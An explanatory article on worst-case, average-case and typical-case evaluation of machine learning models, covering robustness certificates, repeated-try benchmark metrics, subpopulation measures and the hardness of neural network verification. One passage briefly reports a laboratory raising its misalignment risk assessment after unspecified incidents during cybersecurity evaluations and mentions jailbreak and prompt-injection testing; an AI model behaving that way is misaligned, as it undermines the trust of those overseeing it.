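# Worst-case guarantees for evaluating machine learning systems

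## What do worst-case, average-case and typical-case performance mean?

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. For example, an image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, and a language model takes text and returns more text. People usually evaluate a model by running it on a set of test inputs, scoring each output and publishing the average. An average of 95% doesn't show whether the errors fall more or less at random or whether a person who wants a wrong answer can get one every time.

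Average-case performance is the expected result over a stated distribution of inputs. Worst-case performance is the result on the least favourable input in a stated set. Typical-case performance is the result on most inputs drawn from a distribution, which evaluators report as a median or as a bound that holds for all but a small share of cases. A worst-case guarantee is a claim, backed by some justification, that the model performs no worse than a given level on any input in the set, no matter who picks the input or why.

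The vocabulary comes from the analysis of algorithms, where it mostly describes running time. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, compares two ways of sorting a list of n items. MergeSort takes time proportional to n log n, whether or not the list is already in order. InsertionSort takes time proportional to n on a list already in order, but up to n² in general. Neither is faster on every list. Worst-case analysis compares them by the longest time each takes on any list of a given length, and MergeSort does better on that measure. Comparing their average times would first require specifying how likely each list is.

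For a sorting algorithm, the set of inputs is obvious (all lists of length n), and everyone agrees on what a correctly sorted list looks like. For a machine learning system that takes photographs or questions in English, the evaluator has to define both the set of inputs and what counts as a correct output.

### The definitions

Let f be the model, x an input and y its correct answer. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number that grows as the output gets worse; the simplest loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Let D be a distribution over pairs (x, y), and let the input set S be all the inputs that a worst-case claim covers.

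- Average-case loss: E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.
- Worst-case loss: max ℓ(f(x), y), over every x in S.
- Typical-case loss: Q(β), the smallest number q for which P[ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ q] ≥ β, with (x, y) drawn from D.

Setting β to 0.5 gives the median, and setting it to 0.99 gives a loss that at least 99% of draws do not exceed. Finance has long used Q(β) under the name value-at-risk, and *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) applies it to predictive models. The paper treats both the mean and the quantiles as weighted averages of Q(p) as p runs from 0 to 1. The mean weights every p equally, while a quantile puts all the weight on a single p. Spreading the weight evenly over the top 5% gives the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which lies between the mean and the maximum. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies the same set of measures to language models.

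When the loss is just right or wrong, these summaries become blunt. The median loss is 0 for any model that gets more than half of its draws right. The maximum is 1 as soon as a single input in S fails, and if S is the set of all possible photographs, some input almost certainly does. Researchers get a graded number back by giving each test input a small input set of its own. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write the resulting quantity as

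E[max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ within distance ε of x], with (x, y) drawn from D.

This quantity averages the worst loss in the set around each input. If the loss is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for an error, subtracting the average from 1 gives the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly everywhere in the set around them. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls this "robust accuracy" and notes that it equals ordinary accuracy when ε = 0. Uesato and colleagues observe that the measure covers only the neighbourhoods of particular points, so it can look good even when a disastrous input exists far from all of them.

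Typical-case performance can also be defined over changes to a single image. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, draw changes to an image at random and count the image as a failure only if more than a share ρ of them cause an error. With ρ at 0.01, an image passes when at least 99% of the changes are harmless. They argue that a few rare changes account for a disproportionate part of the drawbacks of worst-case training. Ignoring those changes makes sense if changes occur at random, but an adversary doesn't choose at random and needs only one that causes an error.

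### Input sets, perturbation size and specifications

For images, the usual input set contains every image within a given distance of a test image. The perturbation size, ε, is the largest distance allowed, so its meaning depends on how distance is measured. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, describes the common measures. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. For an image with two pixels, the sets would be a square, a circle and a diamond, respectively. An ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255 allows every colour value in the image to change at once by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

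An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered on purpose to make a model fail. Here it means a member of the input set that the model mislabels. Small changes to inputs can greatly reduce accuracy, even in models trained to resist them. *VanillaBench* (2026) collects results for such models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The models correctly label 82–94% of the unaltered test photographs, but only 27–64% when an attack can alter each photograph by up to 8/255.

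A worst-case claim also needs a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) defines verification as deciding whether some property of a network's output holds for every input in a bounded region. For a classifier, the property is that the correct label gets a higher score than every other label. This assumes that ε is small enough for the correct label to stay the same throughout the region. If ε is too large, the region includes images that show something else, and an output that violates the property may no longer be a mistake.

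For language models, whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to score each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A different scoring model or threshold would give different risks for the same language model.

### Worst over what?

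The worst case is most commonly taken over inputs, but evaluators also report the worst score among subgroups of people or data. In distributionally robust optimization, surveyed by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the worst case is taken over probability distributions. The analyst defines a family of distributions consistent with what is known and looks for the decision that performs best under the least favourable one. The result is still an average, so performance on individual inputs may be far worse.

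The model can also vary. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes deep learning systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records whose training involved arbitrary choices, such as the seed of the random number generator. Using a different seed left the ordinary test score intact but changed the results on stress tests, which probe behaviour that matters in use. A guarantee for one trained network therefore does not carry over to another network trained the same way. By contrast, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, use "worst case" to mean the most dangerous version of a model that other people could train from its released weights.

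### Random inputs and random outputs

A language model usually samples its answer at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The outcome therefore depends on two separate draws, the query and the model's answer to it. The analysis of algorithms already allowed for randomness in the algorithm itself. Roughgarden's examples include a randomized test for prime numbers, whose performance on a given number is the probability, over the algorithm's own random choices, that it answers correctly.

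The counterpart for language models is query-level risk, the probability that the model's random output to a given query is harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term elicitation probability for the more general case, where the behaviour need not be harmful. One can then take the mean, a quantile or the maximum of these probabilities across queries. Taking the maximum over outputs as well would be pointless, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives practically every string of text a nonzero probability, so the worst possible output is always terrible.

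One answer per query reveals little about these probabilities. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that a refusal establishes only that one sampled output was safe, and two models that both refuse may differ greatly in how likely they are to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful queries without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per query, choosing the most probable next word at each step, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries. When they sampled 10,000 answers per query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. The two percentages don't conflict, because they measure different things, though some of the harmful answers in the second test may be the judge's mistakes, since it had 10,000 chances to err on each query.

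These summaries can differ widely. Suppose an evaluator has 100 queries, and the probability of a harmful answer is one in a million for 95 of them and 20% for the other 5.

| Summary of the 100 queries | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean risk | about 1% |
| Median risk | one in a million |
| 95th percentile of risk | one in a million |
| Mean risk of the ten worst queries | about 10% |
| Maximum risk | 20% |
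| Chance of at least one harmful answer if each query is asked once | about 67% |

Every row describes the same model. Judged by the median, or even the 95th percentile, it would seem nearly perfect. The mean risk of 1% is ten thousand times the risk of most queries and a twentieth of the risk of the other five. Someone who finds one of those five and asks it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. An evaluator who asks every query once has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no harm. The tiny risks also add up at scale. Angell and colleagues note that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, produce about one harmful output a day on average.

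### Four kinds of evidence, and how they bracket the truth

Evaluators can rarely determine the true worst case directly, so they use evidence that bounds it from above or below.

A proof shows by calculation that no input in the set violates the specification. For a classifier, this means calculating the smallest margin between the right label's score and any rival's across all inputs in the set. If that margin is positive, the set contains no adversarial examples.

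A certificate with stated confidence is the same claim about the whole set, but the method behind it uses random sampling and has a small, known chance of error. Li and colleagues give 99.9% as an example of the confidence level. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the random draws produced a wrong certificate. It is not the share of inputs allowed to fail, which would be a typical-case claim. Both proofs and confidence-based results count as certificates, and a model's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certificate.

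A statistical bound is calculated from a random sample of inputs and applies to the mean or a quantile of performance over the distribution they came from. It supports average-case and typical-case claims, but it doesn't bound performance on a rare input that the sample missed.

An attack searches a set of inputs for one on which the model fails. Finding one proves that the model can fail, but finding none may mean either that the set contains no failures or that the search was too weak. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack.

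Worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and empirical robust accuracy, which is an upper bound. Suppose that of 1,000 test images, 700 survive an attack and 550 have certificates for the same input sets. The attack has shown that the model fails on 300 images, and the certificates prove that it is robust on 550. The other 150 are unresolved, so worst-case accuracy on these images is between 55% and 70%. A stronger attack might lower the upper bound. A better proof method might raise the lower bound, because, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains, a method that approximates too loosely fails to certify some images that are in fact robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that accuracy under attack cannot be lower than certified accuracy. If the proofs are exact, a violation would mean a bug in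 one of the programs.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds on worst-case error varies a lot in practice. Tjeng and colleagues examined small classifiers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. One network had an ordinary error rate of 1.89%. A standard attack raised the error to 4.11%, and the best earlier proof method could guarantee only that the worst-case error was below 5.82%. Tjeng and colleagues' program resolved every test image and found that this error was exactly 4.38%, so the attack had missed a few failures and the earlier bound was too high. For another MNIST network, they could show only that the worst-case error was between 14.36% and 30.81%. For a CIFAR-10 network, with ε at 2/255, the range was 49.84% to 50.20%.

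Such a bracket covers only the test images. Extending it to new images requires a statistical bound, such as the standard Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for a sampling error of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with confidence 1 − δ, where n is the number of images. For 1,000 images and 95% confidence, this error is 3.9 percentage points. The 55% in the example then becomes a guarantee of about 51% for new images, provided that the 1,000 were a random sample from the same source.

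## How do benchmarks report average, typical and worst results?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A reader who had the score of every try could calculate any summary, but published results usually consist of one or two numbers per model. Let N be the number of tasks, and pᵢ the probability that the model succeeds on task i in a single try. The common summaries are then:

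- Mean accuracy: (1/N) Σ pᵢ.
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds: (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].
- pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k tries succeed: (1/N) Σ pᵢᵏ.
- Worst-group accuracy: the lowest mean of pᵢ in any of several groups that the evaluator has named in advance.
- Worst-subpopulation performance: the lowest mean of pᵢ over any subset that makes up at least a share α of the tasks.

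### Three models with the same mean

Suppose three models each have a mean accuracy of 97%. Model A succeeds 97% of the time on every task. Model B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and succeeds 70% of the time on the other 10%. Model C always succeeds on 97% of the tasks and always fails on the other 3%.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 97% | 97% | 97% |
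| Success rate on the median task | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| pass^8 | 78% | 91% | 97% |
| Mean over the worst 10% of tasks | 97% | 70% | 70% |
| Success rate on the worst task | 97% | 70% | 0% |

For model A, pass^8 is 0.97⁸, or 78%. For model B it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7⁸, or 91%. Model A has the lowest pass^8 of the three but the highest success rate on its worst task, while model C has the highest pass^8 and the lowest success rate on its worst task. For any mean success rate m, pass^k is lowest (mᵏ) when the model has the same success rate on every task, and highest (m) when it either always or never succeeds on each task. A high pass^k therefore shows that repeating a task seldom changes the result, but the model may still fail completely on some tasks. Someone who knows which tasks model C always fails can avoid giving it those tasks, but an adversary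 with the same knowledge can make it fail every time.

### Repeated tries

The choice between the two repeated-try measures depends on whether failed attempts can be thrown away. Researchers use pass@k for writing code, where automatic tests can pick out a program that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where every customer with the same request needs the right result. In this benchmark, an agent (a language model that can take actions through software) changes orders or flight bookings for a customer played by another language model. A program then checks whether the database is in the correct state.

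If a model tries a task n times, Yao and colleagues estimate its pass^k on that task as the share of all possible sets of k of those tries that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 tries, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only successes, so the estimate is 47%. Cubing the observed success rate instead gives 51%, and this shortcut is too high on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k consistently underestimates the true value.

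The first results for pass^k are old, but they show how to read it alongside the mean. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single try, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The model therefore succeeded reliably on some tasks and inconsistently or almost never on others, which neither figure shows alone.

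Later benchmarks have adopted pass^k with different values of k, and a pass^3 score can't be compared with a pass^8 score. *T1-Bench* (2026) reports both pass@3 and pass^3. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by mean accuracy to get a consistency ratio, on which model C would score a perfect 1 even though it always fails some tasks. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses three tries per task on one benchmark, two on another and one on a third. With one try, mean accuracy, pass@k and pass^k are equal. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions, ranks models by their average over five tries. Averaging makes the mean more precise but doesn't show whether the five tries agreed.

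Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of accuracy and consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Over those two years, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability rose only slightly. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Consistency was measured by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task. Because this value is 1 whether a model always passes a task or always fails it, the measure is meant to be read alongside accuracy.

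Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, arguing that an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have a good average score. Their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem, because it is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits the most serious kind of violation (severity 1) in 1% of tasks or the least serious kind (severity 0.25) in 4%.

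### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) varies the question as well as repeating it. Google released the benchmark in November 2026, with 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as one seed question and three variations in wording, objects or layout. The strictest score, family pass^4, requires a model to be right consistently across repeated runs and across the variants in a family.

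The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They also scored 100% on the lenient family score, pass@4, which means they got at least one answer right in every family. On the strict family score, pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with it than with text and symbols.

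Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, tested in May and June 2026, got it wrong in at least one of four tries, and if reviewers agreed that a failure on it would look absurd. They deliberately over-represented weak spots, so the 85.8% does not estimate how models do on easy questions in general. It does not measure worst-case performance over easy questions either, because the set contains only prompts that its writers thought of. The exam does show that a model can score 98% on a single try and still have failures that people can find without much effort.

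Inconsistency also explains only some of the failures on visual tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 visual abilities. Before an update added GPT-6 Astra, all eight of its models failed the same 461 of 2,876 items (16%) in all three runs.

### Weak groups and weak subpopulations

Worst-group accuracy is the oldest measure of below-average performance. An evaluator divides the test inputs by region, language, age or some other attribute and reports the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group. The measure is easy to explain, but it misses weaknesses that are spread across the chosen groups.

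A worst-group score can make a model look worse than it is, because the lowest of many noisy averages is usually low by chance. Suppose a benchmark has 50 groups of 20 questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 97% in every group. The chance that at least one group scores 85% or less is about 65%. A worst-group score therefore means little without the number and size of the groups.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, avoid naming groups in advance. The evaluator picks a set of attributes Z and a minimum size α, and looks for the worst expected loss in any subpopulation that is definable by Z and makes up at least a share α of the data. Let μ(Z) be the expected loss given the attributes. The answer is then the average of μ(Z) over the worst share α of cases:

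W(α) = min over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α }.

The minimum occurs when η is the loss that a share α of cases exceed. This is the same kind of tail average that Snell, Zollo and colleagues use, except that it averages expected losses rather than observed ones. The difference matters for Model A above, which errs at random on 3% of its answers. All of the errors fall within the worst 10% of its answers, so 30% of those answers are wrong. But no group of tasks has an error rate above 3%, and a subpopulation measure should show that.

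An evaluator observes individual losses but not μ(Z). Li, Namkoong and Xia's method splits the data in two. On the first part, they train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes. On the second part, they use that model to predict a loss for each case and average the highest fraction α of these predictions. They then swap the two parts, repeat, and average the results. If the second model misses a subpopulation with high losses, the estimate will be too favourable. Their bound on the estimation error also contains a factor of 1/α, so it grows as the subpopulation shrinks, and they conjecture that this is unavoidable. The method works for the worst 20% or 5% of cases but not for the single worst input.

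An evaluator can also run the method in reverse, by setting a maximum acceptable loss and finding the smallest subpopulation size at which the model stays within that limit. Li, Namkoong and Xia call the result a "certificate of robustness", although it is a statistical estimate about group averages and proves nothing about individual inputs.

The results of their two applications, which date from 2021, are of historical interest. The first predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients. Errors varied much more across groups defined by both age and race than across groups defined by either alone, a kind of pattern that worst-group scores miss. A simple linear model did about as well as more complex ones even on small subpopulations, but on the worst 5% every model's error was six times its average. The second application classified land use in satellite images. Four models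 had similar accuracy, about 60%, on images from 2002 to 2013. The model with the best average loss did much worse on weak subpopulations than one that combined two versions of an image model called CLIP. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was 56% accurate and the other was 51% accurate. On the African images, the weakest region, they scored 38% and 31%. In this case, choosing by the subpopulation measure instead of average loss would have given the better model for future data.

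### Uneven performance within a benchmark

Few benchmarks for language models come with attributes like age or region. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) instead groups questions by the model's own behaviour. It clusters questions on which the model assigns similar probabilities to the possible answers, calculates the model's accuracy in each cluster, and measures how evenly performance is spread. For m clusters, let wᵢ be the share of questions in cluster i, aᵢ the accuracy there and ā the overall mean. Each cluster gets a weight qᵢ proportional to wᵢ exp(−((aᵢ − ā)/b)²), where b sets how quickly the weight falls as the cluster's accuracy moves away from the mean. The score, called HARMONY, is −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ / ln m. It runs from 0, when a single cluster carries all the weight, to 1, when the weight is spread evenly.

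They applied it to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open-weight models from five families, and found large differences between benchmarks. When they removed questions that were too similar to one another, accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high scores, such as the reading test BoolQ. It changed substantially on PubMedQA, a biomedical research test with a low score. Overall accuracy on PubMedQA therefore depends partly on how many questions of each kind it happens to include. Larger models performed less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families, but more evenly in Gemma and OLMo.

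HARMONY measures evenness and reveals little about how bad the weakest area is. For example, a model might have 100% accuracy on nine of ten equal-sized clusters and 70% on the tenth. With b at 0.02, which is the minimum Uzunoğlu and colleagues allow and the value their rule gives here, the score is about 0.95. If accuracy in the tenth cluster falls to zero, the score is still about 0.95, because that cluster's weight was already negligible. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend HARMONY as a supplement to accuracy and to results for each subdomain. The subdomain results are more useful than HARMONY for judging the worst case.

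### Testing where the model succeeds half the time

Averages also stop distinguishing between models once most scores approach 100%. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) argue that evaluators learn most from tasks that a model passes about half the time. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, assumes that each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty β, and the probability of a pass is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)), a formula from educational testing known as the Rasch model. Under this formula, one try at a task with pass probability p carries information p(1 − p) about the model's ability. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.029 at p = 0.97, so a try at a task the model passes half the time provides nearly nine times as much information as a try at one it passes 97% of the time.

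Wang and colleagues ran nine open-weight models 40 times on each task to set the tasks' difficulties. They did this separately for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following constrained instructions and resisting a user's pressure to agree. A new model then attempts the tasks that are most informative given its results so far. If its ability is outside the range of the nine models, a search program generates new tasks that the new model passes about half the time. The nine models also attempt the new tasks, which puts those tasks on the same scale.

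The scale held up well when Wang and colleagues left out one of the nine models at a time. They then tested five models from other families. For those within the original nine models' ability range, the quick estimate differed from the estimate based on all the tasks by 0.13 to 0.24 units on average, depending on the category. That would turn a predicted pass rate of 50% into 53% to 56%. Outside the range, the estimates were rougher. On refusing harmful requests, the nine models' abilities ranged from −0.76 to 1.05. Falcon-H1R-7B's quick estimate in that category was 4.91, compared with 3.60 using all the tasks and 3.28 with newly generated tasks added. The five models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the method still needs to be tested on frontier models.

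Adaptive testing ranks models more efficiently than a fixed benchmark. But it loses information about the tails, because the Rasch formula assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. A model whose ability is 4 units above a task's difficulty should pass it 98% of the time. If some quirk makes the model always fail that task, one more failure barely changes its estimated ability, and the adaptive test will probably never select the task. Humanity's First Exam consists of tasks that expose such quirks. Similarly, in *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright on 11 of the 21 abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception.

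### What laboratories report about new models

A system card is the document in which a laboratory describes its tests of a new model. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states its findings mainly as judgements in words, based on different kinds of evidence. The statement that Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" an earlier model on almost all cybersecurity evaluations is based on a comparison of scores. On weapons, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could help a person with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace rare experts. For this claim about capability, the model's best performance matters more than its average. The statement that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 is based only on a search that found none.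 Individual failures also changed one conclusion, as Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

The evaluation organization METR (2026) likewise described its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 in words. It called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, based mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but stressed its uncertainty. Such wording conveys doubt honestly, but readers can't work out a mean, a number of tries or a worst category from it.

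System cards report different risks separately. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the November card under separate headings for biological threats, cybersecurity, agentic safety and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), so readers can see a weak category that an overall safety average would hide. Launch announcements tend to emphasize the best results instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements such as solving two open problems in black hole physics and formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These achievements show that the model can succeed at least once, as pass@k does, but not how often it would succeed again.

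Researchers have paid less attention to reporting than to other parts of evaluation. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation methods from 1981 to 2024. Of the 192 from the main archive of language-processing research, 47% dealt with problems in metrics and 9% with problems in reporting. One remedy proposed in the reviewed papers is to publish the result for each test item. If benchmarks published the number of tries and successes for every task, readers could calculate the mean, pass^k and the average over the worst tenth of tasks.

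## Why is the worst case so hard to establish?

Sets of possible images or texts are far too large for anyone to find a model's worst result by running it on every input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard size for classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. If each can take 256 values, there are about 10^362,500 possible images. Even if the set includes only versions of a single photograph in which each number changes by at most 8/255 of its range, each number can still take up to 17 values, which gives about 10^185,000 images. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), there are about 10^94 prompts of just 20 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion billion of these prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36 of them.

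### What queries alone can establish

A verifier that only queries the model can't skip any inputs. Suppose it tests all but one of the inputs in a set D, finds no failure and declares the model safe. Another model could give the same answers on the tested inputs and fail on the remaining one. The verifier would declare that model safe too, so it isn't sound. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, in the worst case, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the size of D.

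Choosing the queries at random barely helps. If only one of the |D| inputs in D fails, a verifier that tests q different inputs misses it with probability 1 − q/|D|. A 99% chance of finding the failure therefore requires testing 99% of the inputs. Random sampling works much better for estimating how common failures are, because the sample needed doesn't grow with the size of D.

A verifier that reads the model's weights isn't subject to the query bound. It can rule out failures on huge numbers of inputs at once. Suppose a linear model outputs w·x + b for an image x, and a negative output is an error. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the output can't fall below w·x + b − ε Σ|wᵢ|. A computer can calculate this lower bound in a fraction of a second, even though it covers 10^185,000 images.

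Deep networks aren't linear, but some proofs about them also cover sets of this size. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program proved all 18 properties set for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 values at once. These results show that a large number of inputs doesn't by itself prevent a proof, though they don't establish a certified accuracy for the network.

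### Encoding a logic puzzle as a network

The nonlinear units between a network's layers make verification hard. The most common type is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that without such units, checking whether a network can reach a given range of outputs is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. A network with ReLUs can represent logic puzzles that have no known efficient solution.

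The standard example is 3-SAT. The puzzle has variables that are each true or false, and clauses that each join three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. The lecture notes use this formula:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or x₄)

To turn the formula into a network, let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Each clause gets one ReLU that fires when the clause is false:

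- x₁ or x₂ or x₃: ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
- not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃: ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)
- not x₂ or x₃ or x₄: ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The unit for "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" outputs 1 if all three variables are 0, and 0 if any of them is 1. Replacing x with 1 − x for each negated variable gives the other two expressions.

If every input is 0 or 1, the sum of these units is the number of false clauses. But inputs can also take values in between, and setting them all to 0.5 makes all three units output 0 without solving the puzzle. The network's output F is therefore the sum of the clause units plus a term x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This term equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above it, so it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. (The lecture notes use a different combination of ReLUs that is zero at the same two points.)

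| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Clause units | Sum of the extra terms | Output F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

No part of the sum can be negative, so F is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, as in the last row. The specification "F is above 0 for all inputs between 0 and 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that could quickly decide such specifications for every network could also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

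Accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose the puzzle has no solution and each clause contains three different variables. If every input is rounded to the nearest 0 or 1, at least one clause is false, and that clause's unit outputs 1. Moving back to the original inputs lowers the unit's output by at most the total distance its three inputs move, and the extra terms for those inputs add that distance back. F is therefore at least 1 everywhere. Since the lowest value of F is 0 when the puzzle has a solution and at least 1 when it doesn't, estimating that value with an error below 0.5 would be enough to tell whether a solution exists.

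Verification can be hard even for very simple networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves this for networks with only one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to narrow networks by storing all the variables in the base-4 digits of a single input number.

### What NP-hardness implies

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Here, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so the encoding makes verification NP-hard too. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network.

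Failures are easier to confirm than guarantees. Once someone finds an input that violates the specification, running the network once on that input confirms the violation. In general, nobody knows a comparably short proof that no such input exists.

A complete verifier can always fall back on checking combinations of ReLU states one by one. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the network is linear for any fixed combination. With k units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations. Each of the 45 small ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 units and therefore up to about 10^90 combinations. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, some cases took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case. They could do this because many units stay on, or stay off,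 throughout a small input set, and one good bound can eliminate a large group of the remaining combinations.

NP-hardness doesn't imply that hard cases are common. The competition included 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with 2 to 100 variables, encoded as networks in much the same way as above. Half had a solution and half didn't. Four programs solved all 100. Trying every assignment of 100 variables would take about 10^30 attempts, but modern 3-SAT methods routinely solve puzzles of this size without trying them all.

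The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the competition's main track, or 94%. Entrants vote on which sets of cases belong in that track, so the figure doesn't show how verifiers would do on networks in general. Even classifiers trained to be provably robust can be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test in which the same program had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 cases involving six such classifiers and left 5% unsettled.

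Unsettled cases can affect comparisons between models. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, one of these classifiers had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and a wider version had 60.3%. But 6.6% of cases were unsettled for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one, so the wider network could have the higher worst-case accuracy.

### Why text is harder than images

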